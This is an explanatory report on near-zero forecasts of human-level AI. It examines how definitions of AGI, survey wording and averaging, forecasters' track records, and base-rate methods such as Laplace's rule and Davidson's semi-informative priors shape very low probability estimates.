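# Why some observers give human-level AI almost no chance within decades

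## What is being forecast, and what a probability near zero means

In 2015 a commenter in an online discussion of AI risk put the chance of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". Human-level AI means a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from holding a conversation to planning a research programme. Informed people disagree widely about when it will arrive. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, gave it a 50 per cent chance within the decade. That is about half a million times the commenter's figure, over a much shorter period. Differences of temperament might account for a factor of two or three, but a gap this large needs another explanation, and part of it is that people understand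 the question differently.

In this report, a near-zero forecast is a probability below about 1 per cent that human-level AI will arrive by a stated date. The date matters as much as the number. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a forum post, gives a chance of significantly less than 0.1 per cent, but over a much shorter period than the commenter's one in a million. At a constant yearly chance, 0.1 per cent over seven years becomes about 1.2 per cent over the 85 years from 2015 to the end of the century, which is 12,000 times the commenter's figure.

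### Human-level AI, AGI and strong AI

Most sources call human-level AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. "General" distinguishes AGI from narrow systems such as chess programs. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) describes how the term's meaning has changed since the 1990s, when a small group of researchers used it for the goal of building thinking machines at all. Many people now use it for machines that are smarter than any human. Generality and level of ability are separate, however. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (neural networks trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions) were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with those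 early models. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term early, told him that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

"Strong AI" is an older name for human-level AI, but its second meaning causes confusion. *The Turing Trap* (2022) notes that the philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for a computer that "really is a mind", in contrast to weak AI, which is only a powerful tool. Rejecting strong AI in Searle's sense does not imply any limit on what machines will be able to do. A program with no mind could still design a bridge or run a company, and it would count as human-level AI if it could do nearly everything else too.

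After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that there is no generally accepted test. AGI has already arrived on some loose definitions, so giving it a near-zero chance by 2050 makes sense only under a stricter definition, which the forecaster has to state.

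Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several kinds of definition to test the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on a ladder of capability levels, a battery of psychological tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under definitions based on economic substitution, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so some verdicts may be out of date, but the definitions would still conflict if any one verdict changed.

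### How the threshold changes the question

The least demanding definitions cover only thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI. A system could reach 100 per cent without a body and however expensive it was. Hassabis also considers only cognition, but he told the Davos audience that he means all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists, a standard that hardly any individual person would meet.

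Other definitions concern work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter, under which a system must perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They concede that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) avoided this ambiguity in their survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to leave aside anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

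Those two questions look almost the same, since a job is made up of tasks, but Grace and colleagues suspect that respondents may have read them differently. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had considered specific ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, so they may have pictured physical work there while taking "tasks" to mean desk work. If so, a machine that could draft every contract and write every program but could not wire a house would be close to the goal in the tasks question but far from the one in the occupations question.

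The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people picked for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments), excluded physical work from its definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An AI lawyer at three times a human lawyer's price would meet this cost condition but not the one that Grace and colleagues set. The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, rather than asking directly when one would exist, so the forecasts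 also depend on how slow the panel would be to agree.

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* also requires an AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does, and to be at least as reliable and adaptable as a person. A system that could do every office job in the economy would still not qualify if it had needed a million examples to learn what a person learns from one.

If one definition of human-level AI includes everything in another and adds a further condition, the chance of meeting it by a given date must be equal or lower. Some near-zero forecasts are low partly because they use a stricter definition. But Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are held constant, even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation.

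### Four claims that people run together

A person who says that human-level AI "isn't coming" may mean that it is impossible in principle, that it will not come within decades, that current methods will not produce it, or that it will not change the economy quickly. If it is impossible, it will not come within decades and current methods will not produce it, but a person can hold any of the other three views and still think it possible. Only the first two views lead to a near-zero forecast over decades.

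The claim that human-level AI is impossible has serious defenders. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists five works from the dispute over whether AGI is technically feasible at all. Someone who is certain that human-level AI is impossible should give it a probability of zero for every date, but any doubt can raise the forecast above zero. For example, a person who is 90 per cent sure that it is impossible, and who gives it a 30 per cent chance by 2100 if it is possible, should forecast 3 per cent for 2100 (10 per cent of 30 per cent). To get below 1 per cent with the same 30 per cent estimate, that person would need to be about 97 per cent sure that it is impossible.

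Someone can claim that human-level AI is many decades away without taking a view on whether it is possible in principle. They may accept that a machine could do everything a brain does, but think that building one will take a very long time. This claim is the near-zero forecast put into words, and it needs separate support.

Doubts about current methods are much more common than doubts about reaching human-level AI at all, and people often mistake the first for the second. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience in April 2026 that it was "complete BS" to expect large language models to reach human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants systems that learn to predict the physical consequences of their actions, and he has founded a company to build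 them. He said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path. That amounts to a low forecast for 2031 but not necessarily for 2050, and his founding the company suggests that he expects some progress by then. Hassabis also doubts that models built exactly like today's will be enough. He thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary, but Kahn reports that he still expects AGI in five to ten years. Doubts about language models support a near-zero forecast only if one also assumes that nobody will find anything better in the time allowed, and people disagree about that assumption.

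Economic scepticism concerns what happens after human-level AI is built. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread faster, because software travels over existing networks. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, so the economist's forecast is not evidence against the computer scientist's.

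### Priors, odds and evidence

A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Calculating how far the evidence should move the prior is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of one in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999.

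The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes one line:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A laboratory result might be 20 times more probable if human-level AI will arrive this century than if it will not. A person who gave that arrival a 1 per cent chance before seeing the result would move to about 17 per cent (odds of 20 to 99). A person who began at one in a million would move to about 0.002 per cent. Both would have responded correctly to the same result, but only the first person's view would have changed much.

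To reach even odds, the person who began at 1 per cent needs evidence that favours the claim by 99 to one, and the person who began at one in a million needs about a million to one. Independent findings can together supply even the larger ratio, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten such findings, each four times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, give a combined ratio of 1,048,576. Four would take the person at 1 per cent well past even odds. Independent findings are hard to get, however. Two high scores by the same model on similar tests are largely one piece of evidence, and multiplying their ratios as if they were independent overstates the support for the claim.

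The same arithmetic can also lower a probability. Someone who starts at 10 per cent and meets evidence that counts a thousand to one against the claim ends near 0.01 per cent. A near-zero forecast can therefore come from a very low starting point or from very strong evidence. Critics can examine the evidence, but if the forecast depends mainly on the starting point, they have to ask where that came from.

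Ignorance does not justify such a prior. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls, in *On being wrong about AI*, that he used to say human-level AI might take thousands of years for all he knew, and that he thought this expressed radical uncertainty. But that statement is compatible with almost any probability for this century. If a person had no idea when human-level AI would arrive, they might spread the probability evenly over some long stretch of future time. That stretch would have to be 85 million years long to give the 85 years after 2015 a total probability of one in a million. *Overconfident Pessimism* makes the general point that a person who claims to know little about the future cannot also claim to know that a technology is at least so many decades away.

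A person who starts with a prior of exactly zero will stay there even if human-level AI is built, because zero multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the remedy Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Under the rule, only logical contradictions get a probability of zero and only logical truths get a probability of one. Someone who believes they have a proof that human-level AI is impossible should still give some probability to an error in the proof. The rule does not specify how much, so one in a million satisfies it as well as one in ten does.

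Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, and some writers take this as a sign that engineers can produce it too. How much this should raise the prior, before considering any progress in AI, depends on how hard intelligence was to evolve, and on whether it evolved on Earth partly by luck.

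## How far apart the forecasts are

The most recent large measurement of expert opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its members are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In the panel's eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 80 per cent for both experts and superforecasters.

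The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 per cent gives a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These results are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other, but they are far higher than a near-zero forecast.

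The years 2039 and 2065 show how unsure the median expert is, not how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in the panel's earlier forecasts. A median can hide much of that disagreement. It would still be 80 per cent if everyone in the lower half of the panel had answered zero. The median year can also hide very low estimates, since a panelist who saw one chance in a thousand of AGI before 2100 could still name 2050 as the most likely time for it. The institute's summary of the wave does not give the number of very low answers.

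At the other extreme, some people expect much faster progress than the panel does. Murphy and colleagues note that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is defined there as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

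The panel's views have moved in the same direction, but slowly. In mid-2025 and again in Wave 8, the institute asked panelists to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

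### A vote share reported as a probability

Survey reports can easily misstate what people believe, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute's report presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But the panelists had predicted a vote share, which is different from a probability. Someone who is certain that a candidate will win an election with 55 per cent of the vote gives that candidate a 100 per cent chance of winning.

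The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid", and what share of panelists will pick it. In titotal's example, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. This panelist thinks the panel is 90 per cent likely to pick "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and 20 per cent likely to pick it by mistake if it has not. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then:

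0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

If the panelist's own figure is 1 per cent instead of 23, the result is still 21 per cent, so predicting other people's verdicts can completely hide a person's own near-zero forecast.

The institute actually asked about vote shares, which was an even harder question. Under its scoring rule, the best answer was the average of the vote shares expected in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability. Titotal doubts that many panelists worked this out during a long survey, since the question ran to three and a half pages and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell which of the three questions each panelist had in mind.

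The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the format, arguing that a prediction about the panel's verdict can be scored even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, unlike a direct prediction. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepts both points and notes that the criticism concerns only one of 18 questions, but recommends also asking people directly what they believe.

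Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, had another objection that bears more directly on near-zero forecasts. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of reaching that scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at significantly less than 0.1 per cent. A panelist who agreed could only predict votes for "slow", just like a panelist who thought the slow scenario was about right. But Bouchard's figure is hard to defend, because one of the forecasts cited in its support, from the prediction website Metaculus, had a median of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot. A median that close implies a chance far above 0.1 per cent by the end of 2030.

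The AGI question in Wave 8 asks for the probability of a majority verdict, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. But each answer still combines a belief about whether AGI will arrive with a belief about whether the panel will say it has. Someone who gives AGI a 0.5 per cent chance this century, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the other panelists will declare it too early, should answer about 10 per cent, so even a full count of the low answers would miss them.

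### Two similar questions with answers 69 years apart

The largest set of direct answers comes from October 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Grace explains in *FAQ*, a note on the survey's methods, that the team wrote to everyone it could reach, about 20,000 people, and that about 15 per cent took part. The team assigned questions at random, putting the one about every task to 1,714 people and the one about every occupation to 774.

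For all tasks, the combined forecast reached 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. For all occupations, it reached 10 per cent by 2037 and 50 per cent by 2116. The team assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap between the 50 per cent dates must come from the questions or from how the team combined the answers, rather than from differences between the people.

One possible reason is that "occupations" made people think of physical work. Another is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. Just before giving a date for all jobs, the occupations group also had to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and thinking about the hardest case may have led them to choose a later date. Grace and colleagues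 say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

The method of averaging probably widened the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If 40 per cent of respondents are near zero for some year, the average for that year can reach 50 per cent only if the others average 83 per cent. A large group of sceptics can therefore delay the 50 per cent date by decades, and there were more sceptics about occupations than about tasks. But averaging does not explain the whole gap, because Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also found one in the raw answers. Among people asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

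The format of the question affected the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, while the other half gave the chance within fixed numbers of years. For all tasks, the first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. Different understandings of "task" can't explain the gap, since both groups read the same definition. Most respondents evidently had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked, starting from the numbers in the question.

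These effects are consistent across surveys. The gap between tasks and occupations was more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and asking about fixed years gave later dates each time. The forecasts themselves changed much less predictably. The date for all tasks shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. The date for all occupations went from 2136 to 2164 and then back to 2116. A median quoted from this survey can therefore be decades away from the answer the same researchers would have given to a slightly different question, or a year later.

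Adamczewski addresses this by combining the two questions and reporting a range. On that analysis, the median expert gives full automation a 20 per cent chance of being feasible by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. This is a fairer summary than either 2047 or 2116 alone, but it averages over a disagreement about meaning without resolving it.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in the same note on methods. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey of AI researchers in November, but its main result concerns policy. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

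### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2050 or 2100 cannot be checked yet, but some of the people who make them have also made shorter-term ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

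Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Language models also scored higher than expected on three standard tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
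|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about one time in 43, so the olympiad result alone would not discredit the superforecasters. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss, although the same advances in language models led to several of them, so they count for less than four independent surprises would. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

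Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. So people with good general forecasting records still underestimated AI.

More recent checks point the same way. In Wave 8, the institute asked LEAP panelists how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organisation METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the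 general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This result favours Todd's 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he lists his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

This counts heavily against a near-zero forecast that relied mainly on test scores rising slowly, but much less against one based on the view that the tests measure the wrong things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. He disagrees with forecasters who have shorter timelines largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, and less about how fast the scores will rise.

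Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030. Superforecasters put it at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. But *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, a forum post that collects such forecasts, gives the superforecasters' figure for 2050 as 21 per cent. It also reports that in the same year another group of superforecasters, at the company Good Judgment, gave AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2100. The LEAP superforecasters' 80 per cent in 2026 rests on a different definition and a different panel, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Even before ChatGPT, however, the typical superforecaster put the chance of AGI within decades well above zero.

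### How many people are near zero

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, which combines both questions, provides the best available estimate. A quarter of the researchers gave full automation less than a 1 per cent chance of being feasible by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60 per cent. For feasibility by 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25 to 100 per cent, so fewer than a quarter of the researchers can have put the chance near zero.

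The figure of a quarter depends partly on the curves that Adamczewski fitted. Half of the respondents were never asked for a chance below 10 per cent, and their position in 2048 comes from a line drawn through the dates they gave. The raw answers of the other half, who gave probabilities for fixed periods, need no such step:

| Question and period | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
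| All tasks within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| All tasks within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| All tasks within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| All occupations within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| All occupations within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| All occupations within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

About 15 per cent of respondents gave an answer at or below the 15th percentile. For the question about all occupations within 50 years, that percentile was zero, so at least 15 per cent of those researchers saw essentially no chance by 2073. For the question about all tasks within 40 years, it was 10 per cent, so fewer than 15 per cent can have been near zero. The change of wording was enough to make the sceptical group larger, even with ten more years allowed.

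The answers about occupations were also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100 per cent. A few people were far more sceptical than the rest. The average wait for a 10 per cent chance of automating all occupations was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40 years, so someone must have given an enormous number. The average for automating all tasks was 41 years, which means nobody can have given a number that large.

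Near-zero forecasts were therefore a minority view among AI researchers in 2023, but not a rare one when the question covered every job, including physical ones. It is unknown how many researchers still held that view in late 2026. Expert forecasts have moved earlier since 2023, but a change in the median does not show whether researchers with near-zero forecasts changed theirs.

The surveys are even less informative about how low the lowest forecasts are. A researcher who writes "0%" may mean that the event is impossible, or that it has one chance in 200, rounded down, or one in a million, which is 5,000 times less likely. Grace discusses the opposite worry, that people unused to probabilities write 5 per cent when they mean something like 0.01 per cent. Averages also hide such differences. Adamczewski points out that the average of 1 per cent and 10 per cent is 5.5 per cent, and that replacing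 the 1 per cent with 0.1 per cent lowers it only to 5.05.

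## How low a forecast can go on base rates and calibration

Many sceptics rely on the fact that people have tried for decades to build human-level AI and have not succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) used a thought experiment like this one to ask how much that record of failure alone should count. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting from which AI researchers date their field. Once a year they learn whether anyone has built human-level AI, but they learn nothing else about the field, including chess programs and language models. By the end of 2026 they have heard "no" 70 times.

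### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to forecast from a base rate comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

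For AI, each year of research is a trial. If the yearly chance of success is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m years will also fail once n years have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within those m years is the remainder:

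m / (n + m + 1)

If each of the past 70 years counts as a failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives human-level AI a 24/95 chance, or about 25 per cent, of arriving in the 24 years to the end of 2050. For the 74 years to the end of 2100, the chance is 74/145, or 51 per cent.

These figures are too high because the rule starts with absurdly high odds. Before any failures, it gives research a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in its first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. Davidson calculates that it falls to 83 per cent if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99 per cent if it lasts a month. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's summary of the same work, compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for only another month. Anyone who knows about buildings would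 expect it to last much longer, just as anyone who knows about research would not have expected a project this ambitious to succeed in its first year.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson's solution is to keep Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the starting point. The first-trial probability is the chance of success that they would have given the first year of AI research, before seeing any failures. If it is 1/k, the chance of success within the next m years, after n failures, becomes:

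m / (k + n + m − 1)

Setting k to 2 gives Laplace's rule. A forecaster who gave the first trial a 1/k chance of success in 1956 was also giving a 50% chance of success within k − 1 years, which makes the first-trial probability easier to judge.

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compares AGI with four kinds of achievement. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and argues from them that the probability should be above 1 in 3,000. He counts only two cases of technology transforming work and society, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, but assumes that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly. This gives an upper limit of about 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year.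 He also sets an upper limit of about 1 in 100, because a higher figure would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs if the same method were applied to other technologies now under development.

Davidson settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of about 1 in 300. He also ran versions in which trials accumulate with the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Both were growing fast, so each calendar year contained several trials. After weighting these versions and reserving some probability for AGI being impossible, he put the chance of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036 (range 1 to 18 per cent) and 20 per cent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 per cent). He calls the choices behind these numbers highly subjective.

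With one trial per calendar year and 70 failures by the end of 2026, the formula gives:

| First-trial probability | Success by 2050 | Success by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 25% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 24,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A forecast of 0.1 per cent by 2050 therefore needs a first-trial probability of about 1 in 24,000. The 70 years of failure then make almost no difference, lowering the yearly chance only from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 24,070. The forecaster must have believed before anyone tried that the work would probably take some 24,000 years. Davidson likewise concluded that failure up to 2020 could not by itself justify a forecast much below 5 per cent for AGI by 2036, and that anything lower had to come from already believing AGI was extremely hard.

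Davidson thinks a first-trial probability below 1 in 3,000 would be difficult to justify, and in the table, 1 in 3,000 gives a chance of under 1 per cent by 2050. A very pessimistic reading of the base rates can therefore support a forecast just below 1 per cent for 2050, though not for 2100. It cannot support anything like the 2015 commenter's one in a million by the end of the century, which would require a first-trial probability of about 1 in 85 million.

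One objection is that research is not a series of identical trials. If AGI requires many steps in order, the chance of success is tiny in the early years and rises as the steps are completed. Davidson tested models of this kind and found that after a few decades the yearly chances they gave were within a factor of two of his own. But those models assume no knowledge of how many steps remain. A sceptic who knows that many remain could go lower, but only by relying on evidence about AI itself, which the person in isolation does not have.

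### What could justify one chance in 24,000

A success rate of 1 in 24,000 a year means that if 240 comparable projects each ran for a century, about one would succeed. Davidson's 11 successes fit that rate only if the same class also contains about 2,600 projects that ran for a century and failed. He admits that his list favours successes, but the bias would have to be enormous to leave out that many failures.

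His reviewers suggested less flattering comparisons, including immortality, teleportation, soothsaying and turning lead into gold cheaply. People have wanted some of these things for thousands of years without getting them. But their list also includes flying to the moon, which people managed in 1969 after a very long wait. Someone in 1950 who counted every year since antiquity as a failed attempt would have badly underestimated the chance of reaching the moon, because nobody in antiquity could have built a rocket.

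Counting failures from an earlier date makes the forecast much lower only if every year counts equally. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began, so that the failures go back to 5000 BC. With equal years, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 then gives only 0.2 per cent by 2036. Davidson calls this misleading because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast returns to about 3 per cent.

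Asking how likely it is that this century is the most important in history gives a much lower starting point. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says this line of thought was close to his own biggest source of hesitation. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this is plainly not a randomly chosen century, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. A low prior for "most important century" also doesn't imply a low prior for human-level AI, which could arrive in 2060 even if some later century mattered more.

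Sceptics also point to the field's history of failed predictions. An Open Philanthropy review that Karnofsky draws on found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs built for narrow commercial uses. The field therefore had one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, not one every decade.

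Even a worse record of past predictions would not justify a forecast near zero. When someone predicts human-level AI by 1985 and it fails to appear, that failure is already counted in the 70 years without it. Treating the bad prediction as further evidence that the task is hard mostly counts the same years twice. The bad prediction does show that the person who made it is a poor guide, so their next prediction should change a listener's view very little. Forecasters whose shorter-term predictions came due in 2025 and 2026 mostly made the opposite mistake and expected slower progress than occurred.

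### The 2015 exchange over tiny numbers

Most people who give very low probabilities do so because they feel sure, not because they worked from base rates. An argument in August 2015 was about whether anyone can be that sure.

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, criticised effective altruists, who try to work out where charitable money does the most good, for their interest in AI risk. Some of them argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction would be worth a great deal. Matthews objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". For all anyone knew, he wrote, giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, might reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷ or by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point.

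The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He read the smaller number as 10⁻⁶⁶, although Matthews's arithmetic implies 10⁻⁶⁵, and he later gave it as 10⁻⁶⁷. To convey its size, he described a researcher who has just won the lottery for the second time running and is then sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists on the day that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in a presidential election. He multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. The comparison shows that people have no feel for such small numbers. But Matthews had used the figure to illustrate how little anyone knew, and it was about the effect of a donation, not the chance that human-level AI would arrive.

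Alexander next answered commenters who did make forecasts about AI. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, had published an online calculator in which users entered their probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century. The lowest option was 0.01 per cent, and several people complained that this was far too high, including the commenter who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

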